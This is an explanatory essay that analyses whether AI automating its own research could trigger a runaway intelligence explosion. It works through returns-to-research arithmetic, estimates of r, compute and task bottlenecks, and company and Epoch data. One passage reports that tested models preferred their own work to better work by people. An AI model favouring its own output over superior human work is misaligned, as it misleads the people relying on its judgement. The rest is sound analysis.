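The exam results also show small differences in reliability growing when every answer has to be right, as in the 100-step calculation. The exam's strictest score requires a model to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts (91.2 against 97.8 per cent) and by 29.4 points on the strictest score.

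But they grow less than they would if errors were independent. Sixteen independent attempts at 97.8 per cent would all succeed about 70 per cent of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all sixteen 92.4 per cent of the time. It repeatedly got the same few questions wrong. A model with errors concentrated in this way will finish more of the long projects that avoid its weak points, but retrying will not help with the others.

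Judgement may be one of those weak points in research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. According to Faisal, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was borderline by METR's standard, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

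The best remaining argument for the threshold model is based on AI's uneven abilities. If research needs judgement as well as coding and mathematics, a system that is superhuman at coding and mathematics but lacks judgement may still achieve little alone. Once its judgement becomes good enough, the whole system could improve abruptly, even though no single skill did. The same unevenness also supports Christiano's intermediate stage, because people can supply the judgement in the meantime and already get a good deal of use from AI's other skills.

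Outsiders may not see such a change when it happens. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. METR's regular time-horizon measurements cover public models, and OpenAI's chart of losses includes one internal model, plotted well below the last model the company released.

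## When does self-improvement run away? The arithmetic of returns

AI could cross a feedback threshold without any jump in ability, so the fairly smooth progress of the past few years does not rule out such a threshold. Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Both are difficult to measure, but the arithmetic connecting them is simple.

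### Forty breakthroughs a year

Scott Alexander's calendar of discoveries in the *Superintelligence FAQ* gives a good starting point. His AI begins on 1 January at a pace of forty breakthroughs a year, or one every 9.1 days, and each breakthrough makes it 10 per cent faster. The second therefore takes 8.3 days, the third 7.5, and so on. Each gap is shorter than the last by the same factor, so even infinitely many of them add up to a finite period:

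9.125 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 9.125 × 11 ≈ 100 days

On 11 April the AI becomes infinitely fast. The time remaining is always eleven times the current gap between breakthroughs, so the AI would reach one breakthrough per second only eleven seconds before the end. Alexander's own dates are slightly earlier, and he has it reaching that pace by late on 29 March. The growth is also faster than the exponential growth he describes, which would never reach infinity.

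The two weeks' difference hardly matters. A bigger problem is the assumption that the hundredth breakthrough takes no more work than the first. If each breakthrough instead takes 10 per cent more work than the one before, the extra work offsets the AI's 10 per cent gain in speed, and the gap between breakthroughs stays at nine days. If each takes 15 per cent more work, the gaps get longer.

| Extra work for each new breakthrough | Each gap, compared with the last | Result |
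|---|---|---|
| none | 9% shorter | infinite speed on 11 April |
| 5% | 4.5% shorter | infinite speed on 20 July |
| 10% | the same | 45 times as fast after a year |
| 15% | 4.5% longer | 9 times as fast after a year |

In this example the feedback threshold is at 10 per cent, where the two rates balance. At 15 per cent the AI's improvement does not run away, but it is still large. The AI is nine times as fast after one year and about 25 times as fast after two. Its percentage growth rate keeps falling, although it never stops improving.

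### Adding and multiplying

In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Roth, who had enjoyed Alexander's essay, tried to find out what it assumed. He wrote down a toy model with two quantities, the research accumulated so far, R, and the AI's intelligence, I:

dR/dt = I and I = R^α

Research proceeds at a rate equal to intelligence, and intelligence is some power of the research already done. The exponent α sets how much a further unit of research helps, and the model behaves in three ways:

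- If α is below 1, intelligence grows only as a power of time. At α = ½ it rises in a straight line, and at α = ⅔ it rises with the square of time.
- If α is exactly 1, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If α is above 1, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

Roth also tried a much harsher case, in which intelligence is the logarithm of research. After a million steps, intelligence had not reached 17. He regarded α = 1 as the case with no diminishing returns. Since most creative work does have diminishing returns, he concluded that the intelligence explosion depended on AI design being a rare exception.

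His readers disagreed about what counts as normal. At α = 1 every unit of research adds the same amount of intelligence, but many discoveries multiply it instead. A trick that makes a program 10 per cent faster does so whether the program was slow or fast. If every unit of research raises intelligence by 10 per cent, intelligence equals 1.1^R, which grows faster than any power of R and reproduces Alexander's calendar. Roth agreed that this made stronger feedback more plausible, and said he had not thought of it. One reader pointed to semiconductors, where performance had grown exponentially while research spending grew exponentially at a lower rate. That pattern implies an α above 1.

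Roth's first equation sets the scale for I by defining an intelligence of 2 as one that does research twice as fast as an intelligence of 1. The feedback threshold therefore depends on how much research each mind does in a day, not on how many times cleverer one is than the other. This answers another reader's complaint that the three regimes mean nothing until somebody says what I measures, a problem that also affected Thorstad's argument about linear gains.

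### The Jones equation

Economists had been working on a more general version of this problem for decades. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces technology, and most recent work on the intelligence explosion uses some form of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it for AI software as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

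- A is the quality of the software. It is easiest to think of it as efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of compute.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A improves.
- E is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- λ (lambda) is the effect of adding researchers at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
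- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

With a fixed human staff and a β above 0, progress gradually slows. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting that into the equation gives

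dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers therefore define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, and the feedback threshold is r = 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three regimes as Roth: growth that dies out, a "knife-edge" of steady exponential growth, and self-sustaining acceleration.

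r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If λ is 1, r equals Roth's α. In the variations on Alexander's calendar, r is about 2 when each breakthrough takes 5 per cent more work than the last, and about 0.7 when each takes 15 per cent more.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad and other critics rely heavily on evidence that research is becoming less productive. The main source is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Cunningham and colleagues summarise such work as showing that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing at a stable rate. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains that can't be repeated. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) mentions removing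 duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

This is good evidence that β is above 0. It doesn't show that r is below 1, because r also depends on how quickly the research workforce grows in response. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains how progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work at once and spared them from repeating what others had done. Progress accelerates when these gains outweigh the growing difficulty.

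Moore's law is the clearest example. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold rise in research effort, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. That puts r near 5. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's paper on automating AI research, give similar figures of about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. They warn that both may be too high. The figures also include spending on equipment, so r for labour alone would be lower. In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than income per person, so r is below 1.

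Ideas have become harder to find both in a field with an r of about 5 and in an economy with an r below 1, so Thorstad's evidence alone cannot show which of them AI software resembles.

### Estimates for AI software

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Comparing that rate with the growth in the number of researchers gave a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other software were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems.

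They also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. That gives an r of 4, which they advise treating with extra caution. Rates of improvement also varied widely, and nearly half of the families of algorithms had barely improved.

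They thought r might be up to twice as high if the estimates included techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning, because the gains from these multiply the gains from better training. Counting new abilities, and not just old ones achieved with less compute, might double r again. These adjustments raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the data came from a period when researchers had more compute every year, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips. The adjustments are reasonable, but they rest more on judgement than on measurement and are large enough to move r across the threshold.

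Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise and included language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared it with estimates of software progress. Their central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models had the highest value, and only their 90 per cent interval lay entirely above 1.

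| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, cited by Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4–2.7 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, training | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 | Tadepalli |

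Several of these estimates share Epoch's data or its statistical method, so the agreement among the estimates is weaker support than six or eight separate measurements would provide. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation of progress after full automation, also relies on computer vision for its central value of 1.2. The economic model *GATE* (2025) takes its value of 1.25 from an earlier Epoch survey.

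Ho and Whitfill acknowledge flaws in their data. Papers on language are a poor record of the work behind language models. For example, the transformer, the design that nearly all such models use, depends on residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision. They also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Some of the errors would make their estimates of r too low. If university research also counts, and has grown more slowly than research at companies, the same progress came from less additional effort than Ho and Whitfill assumed.

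Their second method used records from OpenAI since late 2022. Training efficiency across the industry was improving about threefold a year, while OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, yields an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues also get about 1, from efficiency and research inputs that both tripled each year.

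The two methods differ mainly in whether they count compute as part of the research effort. Adding AI researchers without adding chips would increase labour but not compute. Using a standard formula for combining the two, Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding compute fixed would cut all their estimates to about a third of their value, leaving them all below 1. The formula may be wrong for AI research, but the calculation shows how much the favourable estimates depend on how compute is treated.

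*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reasonably concludes from the earlier estimates that returns high enough for runaway growth are plausible, but that the evidence does not settle the matter. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

### How fast an explosion would be

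Chan and colleagues worked out what would follow if the central estimates held. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They started from the recent pace, at which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. After about eight and a half doublings, or roughly seventeen months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

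The value of λ in this calculation, 1.40, is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, though one would expect them to get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either number in it. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon also depends on λ. With r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

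The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Starting from 4.5 months assumes that full automation brings no immediate gain. But Chan and colleagues estimate that one large developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such a company employs. Eth and Davidson therefore assume that the first doubling after full automation takes one month, which shortens the seventeen months to less than four.

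The effect of r is easier to see if the first doubling takes 30 days and λ is 1. Each later doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as large.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to 32-fold | Time to about 1,000-fold | Infinite in the formula after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 296 days | 4.4 years | never |
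| 0.9 | 8% longer | 176 days | 435 days | never |
| 1 | the same | 150 days | 300 days | never |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 133 days | 230 days | 491 days |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 105 days | 144 days | 167 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 73 days | 80 days | 81 days |

Even if r is 0.7, well below the threshold of 1, software becomes about thirty times as efficient within a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the recent yearly gain from better software, better chips and more spending combined. The gain would come when AI could already do all of its own research, and a government or company that relied on r being below 1 would still face a difficult year.

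### What the condition assumes

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. That has not happened yet, although Anthropic reports that between March and August 2026 the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. While people still do part of the work, doubling software efficiency does not double the research done, so the feedback is weaker than it would be under full automation.

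Cunningham and colleagues worked out a version of the threshold for this intermediate stage, measuring AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the return to research is about 1, feedback sustains itself when each one-point rise in the index increases research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff said in a later survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

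By this measure, AI research had not crossed the feedback threshold over that period, and the fourfold figure is probably too generous. But 9 per cent is an average, so the first points may have added very little and the latest ones much more. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Full automation also has to increase the right kind of labour. The equation treats a twofold gain in efficiency as a twofold gain in researchers, but many mediocre researchers may never produce what one very good researcher does. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. If greater ability is worth more than greater numbers, progress that makes AI more capable could feed back more strongly than the equation allows and make an explosion more likely.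 If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks it cannot do will hold research back, which is why Tadepalli requires two conditions where other writers require one.

The equation also assumes that r stays constant, which can't last forever. Software running on a fixed stock of chips must have some maximum efficiency, and r is zero once it gets there. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit should lie only just above the first systems that can automate AI research. Developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that the software could still become much more efficient. If the first doubling took one month and r stayed at 1.4 for only ten doublings, software would still become a thousand times as efficient in about five months.

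The value of r might fall much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", periods in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own training that it is good at and then runs out of improvements to make. A routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves and the feedback stops. Someone who measured r during a growth spurt could easily mistake the spurt for the start of an explosion.

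Finally, Jones designed his equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It gives absurd results when applied to a workforce that grows a thousandfold in months. With enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It also has no separate term for the time it takes to train each successor, a delay that the philosopher Toby Ord has analysed. The dates in the table's last column are therefore useful only for comparing one value of r with another.

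### The keyhole again

Yudkowsky's keyhole, the narrow gap between dying out and exploding, corresponds to r = 1. He was right that steady exponential growth occurs only there, but a process with r close to 1 can look steady for a long time. If the first doubling takes one month, software becomes 32 times as efficient in 176 days when r is 0.9 and in 133 days when r is 1.1. Even a careful observer would struggle to tell the two processes apart for several months, although in the formula doublings keep getting slower at 0.9 and efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time at 1.1.

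Starting speed also matters more than his argument suggests. If r is 1.1 and the first doubling takes six months, about the pace Eth and Davidson estimated for human researchers in 2025, the formula doesn't reach infinity for eight years. When r is near 1, progress stays close to its starting pace, which people set. This supports the reader who told Yudkowsky that an AI starts out tied to the human timescale.

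If r is 3, Yudkowsky's picture is about right, because software that starts out doubling every month reaches the formula's infinity in 81 days. Estimates range from below 0.5 to above 3, so nobody can rule this out. But most of the central estimates for AI lie between 0.8 and 1.9, much closer to the keyhole at r = 1 than he thought likely. There is no known reason why r should be near 1, and better data may well change the estimates.

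People could also deliberately keep the process near the knife-edge. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might impose restrictions when progress seemed too fast and lift them when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. That would work only while people could still slow the AI down.

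## Could compute or unautomated work stop the feedback?

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all of the research and that only the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. Critics reply that some other step will hold research back. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of it instantly. The remaining 10 days stay as they were, so the project goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in those tasks will make it go eleven times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

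1 / (1 − p + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

An AI that does half the work instantly speeds up the whole less than one that does nine-tenths of it ten times as fast. Figures for coding speed can therefore be misleading. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that if half of the original work at Anthropic was something other than coding, and nothing can replace it, then output could at most double even if coding took no time.

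Any such ceiling would eventually end a runaway process. But a tenfold speed-up would still produce ten years of progress, at today's pace, in one year, and the ceiling rises as AI takes over more of the remaining work. For critics to be right that the feedback would stop early, the process must include a necessary step that AI can't take over. Compute for experiments is the best candidate, because software alone can't make new chips.

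### Can researchers replace chips?

Labour would be plentiful once AI could do research as well as an expert. Chan and colleagues estimate that there would be millions of artificial researchers, based on the roughly ten trillion tokens a day that OpenAI's chips can generate. An AI uses about half a million tokens to do a researcher's day of work, so the chips could support about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Chips would also be needed to run the experiments.

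In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out whether so much labour could make up for a fixed stock of chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi company with 100 cars gains nothing by putting 200 drivers on the same shift, so its σ is zero. A farmer can pull up weeds by hand or spray them, and will switch to spraying when wages rise, so σ is high. In AI research, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute.

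If σ is high, good researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments and choosing more carefully which to run. If σ is low, untested ideas accumulate. The table shows how much faster research could go with unlimited labour and a fixed stock of chips, if labour and compute contribute equally at the start.

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
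| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | about 500-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

When σ is above 1, r > 1 is enough for runaway growth, as before. When σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research, which is 2 if that share is half. When σ is below 1, growth can run away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed human staff could then set off an explosion too, so they conclude that an explosion is implausible when σ is below 1. They are right about growth without end, but a σ of 0.9 would still allow a very large acceleration first.

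To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted, and looked at how that mix changed with prices.

Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's best model, since larger models may need larger experiments, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their theory does not allow a value below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments of that size.

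One company's records can give both answers, depending on whether σ is calculated from compute or from full-size experiments. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to salaries and the company quadruples its compute per employee, σ for compute is 2. But suppose its best model has also grown over the same period and now takes eight times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment then costs four times as much relative to a salary, and the company can run only half as many per employee, so σ for experiments is ½. Similarly, at the real companies, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, while a full-size experiment became more expensive.

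Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The raw-compute estimate uses better data, but if its assumptions were right, allowing for the size of training runs would not have changed the answer, and it did. Applying either estimate to a thousandfold increase in researchers with a fixed stock of chips also requires extrapolation, because no company in the sample went through such a change.

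### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

The two estimates differ in how large they assume a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size run takes. A constant saving of this kind does not affect Whitfill and Wu's conclusion, but a growing one would, because the supply of useful experiments would increase without any new chips. The saving would grow if each generation of AI were better at drawing conclusions from small runs.

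Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient training would not achieve this by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for full-size models in the same proportion. They consider the evidence on small experiments mixed. Researchers can already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small runs, but some techniques may show a benefit only at full size.

Techniques of that sort also give critics a reason to distrust the estimates of r. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations. The researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. All other changes together raised efficiency about 2.6-fold in those eleven years. If those were the only gains to continue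 once the stock of chips stopped growing, r would be roughly 0.1, given how fast the laboratories have been adding staff.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because an explosion would start from today's much larger training runs, not those of 2012. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the bias depends on how much compute grew between the discovery of a technique and the measurement of its benefit. In his invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with three times the compute of its 2025 model, and its old methods would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to do as well. The new methods therefore appear 3.3 times as efficient as the old, but when tested at the 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

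Davidson expects the effect on r to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. He may be right, but with estimates of r near 1, even a small correction could put it below 1. The correction in his example reduces the yearly growth rate by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9.

Frontier training runs may also have grown less than outsiders thought. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This counts against the idea that progress needs ever larger models and therefore ever larger experiments. Public estimates of training compute have typically been too high, which casts some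 doubt on Whitfill and Wu's data, because they include such estimates for earlier models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his point about algorithms, because researchers use chips to find out which algorithms work.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The other possible bottleneck is work that AI cannot yet do. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, built a model of it in October 2026. His paper concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, one that comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays fixed. He divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress:

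- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is how much useful work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

An intelligence explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks still done by humans would limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If it only became more capable, the same chips would have to handle more tasks, and the population of artificial researchers would never grow.

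The tenfold limit is a special case of Tadepalli's model. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and no task can make up for another, a fixed human staff can get at most ten times as much research done, however cheap AI becomes. But tasks may be partly interchangeable. A laboratory short of people to plan experiments might plan each one less carefully and run more of them. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for research tasks, the limit at 90 per cent rises to about 370-fold. The critics' arithmetic is correct, but the limit depends heavily on this elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI research.

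Each of his conditions requires a ratio to exceed 1. Efficiency returns (r) are measured mainly by the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human work doubles when total research effort doubles.

For efficiency, he estimates that the compute needed for a given piece of work fell about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories grew nearly 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.07 times for every doubling of staff. For capability, he attributes 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizons since 2023 to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

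| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident about which of the two ratios is lower. Efficiency returns were lower in 80 per cent of simulations, so the cost of running AI is more likely to stop an explosion than the tasks AI cannot do. Most critics would have guessed the opposite. The pace of efficiency gains matters far more than anything else he varied. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

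The high capability figure assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, which is a weak assumption. A researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which of five experiments to run, and AI may be worse at that than at a week of programming. If so, the human share of research is shrinking more slowly than the time horizon implies, and capability could be the bottleneck after all.

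Tadepalli also leaves out the compute used for experiments, so he cannot settle the question that Whitfill and Wu raised. Including it would make an explosion less likely. He also leaves out two possibilities that would make one more likely. An explosion could come from AI having better judgement about research than any human, and AI could automate all the work, whereas he assumes that some always remains for people.

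### How much AI research AI already does

The AI companies have the best evidence on automation. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, collected what the companies had published by September 2026. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. OpenAI reported that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance. Google said that AI assists, to varying degrees, with almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or generating research ideas.

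Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure, along with measures of human oversight and of how a company divides its compute. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. This method produced the 26 per cent figure for the share of research and development that AI completed in August with only high-level supervision. By Amdahl's law, making 26 per cent of the work instantaneous would speed up the whole by only about a third. The real gain is larger, because AI also helps people with much of the remaining work, but that help is harder to measure.

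Anthropic published neither the categories nor their individual ratings, so outsiders cannot see which work remains unautomated. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty research tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The scores are Epoch's own judgements, not records of work inside a laboratory.

AI sometimes beats people at research. Chan and colleagues cite systems that did better than human experts at solving an AI safety problem and, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work. One automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshop standards can be looser than those for the main programme. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

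Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow the feedback:

- *Diminishing returns.* The estimates of r suggest that these would not prevent an explosion, though the data are thin.
- *Compute and data.* The evidence on compute is mixed. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead make their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research allows much the same, but in biology the feedback comes from slow and costly work in the physical world.
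- *Tasks that are hard to automate.* Fast enough automation could in theory overcome these, but nobody has good data on which tasks will resist or how much they matter.
- *Slow processes.* Training runs, which can take three months or more, are the main example.

They judge that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Naam (2026) is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He expects very rapid progress, but calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Both judgements draw on the same economic model, by Cunningham and colleagues. Its results are sensitive to how much the most recent systems have helped, which outsiders can barely observe.

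### AI on real research work

Independent tests show weaker results than the companies' figures. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a new machine-learning technique. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement.

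The test was hard, since a published technique is a success among many failed human attempts. Owen and Bye have also used only one technique so far. But the feedback depends on new techniques of this kind, so a laboratory in which AI writes four-fifths of the code could still have to wait for people to come up with ideas worth coding.

Epoch AI also tested whether AI could do its own staff's work. In February 2026 a senior researcher, Anson Ho, tried AI on his tasks, and it failed all of them. By October Epoch had made this a regular evaluation, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

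In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

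That last weakness matters for feedback because a system that cannot tell good research from bad can produce a lot of research without making progress, which people then have to sort. Epoch studies AI and does not build frontier models, so its work differs from a laboratory's. Still, these tests support the view that judgement is the slow step. They also show how quickly the gap can close, since the best Claude model's score rose 17 points within about a month.

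### Ten times the labour, twice the progress

By November 2026 the dispute had a real case to work with, METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, mainly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from this to ask how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, since companies also train on more compute. For progress as a whole to double, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
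2. Researchers need compute to test their algorithms. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is encouraging but not strong evidence, because staff impressions are unreliable and each step of Cotra's estimate involves a guess.

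If she is roughly right, the bottleneck is already limiting progress, since making researchers ten times as productive has only doubled its pace. Even that doubling counts against the most extreme version of the criticism, in which labour is useless without more experiments. Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the earlier pace, with AI plausibly the cause of the doubling. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

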